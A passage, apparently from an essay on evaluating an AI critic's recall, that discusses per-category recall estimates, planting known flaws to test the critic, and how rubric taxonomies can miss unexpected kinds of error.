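| Insufficient contrast | 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Unsupported claims | 20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 12 | 40 | 28 |

The critic's reports look equally thorough, but the reader should spend her time, or an expert's, on the unsupported claims. An overall recall of 0.50 would not show this difference. The estimate doesn't identify the flaws the critic missed, and it works only if the critic performs about as well on her documents as it did in the test. It also fails when there are no flags, because the formula then always gives zero.

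She could also plant a few flaws, for example by changing numbers she knows are correct, and see whether the critic reports them. This tests the critic on the actual document without requiring her to judge the rest. If it misses four of five changed numbers, she has good reason not to assume that the other numbers are correct just because it didn't flag them. But five planted flaws give only a rough estimate of how often it misses errors.

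None of the trials above tested a taxonomy with people who couldn't check the work. The plain rubric in the iRULER study is the closest comparison, but the students could read their own essays and judge the advice. A long list of criteria can also be a burden. In a related experiment where participants wrote their own rubrics, one said there were so many criteria that they didn't know which part to focus on.

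A taxonomy can't reveal flaws that it doesn't cover, such as the misspelled "Prototfiping" on the slide about prototyping. Anyone who could read the slide would notice that omission. But someone who relies on a critic to review a medical or financial document may not know enough to see that an important category is missing. A complete set of answers for the existing categories could then make her overconfident.

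People can sometimes find gaps in a list of criteria by using it. Bai and colleagues had six participants write a rubric, apply it to a text and revise it. One realized that the criterion for organization also measured grammar, and made it more specific. Another said that grading with the rubric straight away exposed its flaws. These participants understood the texts well enough to notice when a score seemed wrong, which a person who can't check the work may be unable to do.

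Adding an "other" category lets the critic report unexpected flaws. But the critic still has to detect them, and its recall cannot be measured for kinds of flaw that no one has thought to label or plant.
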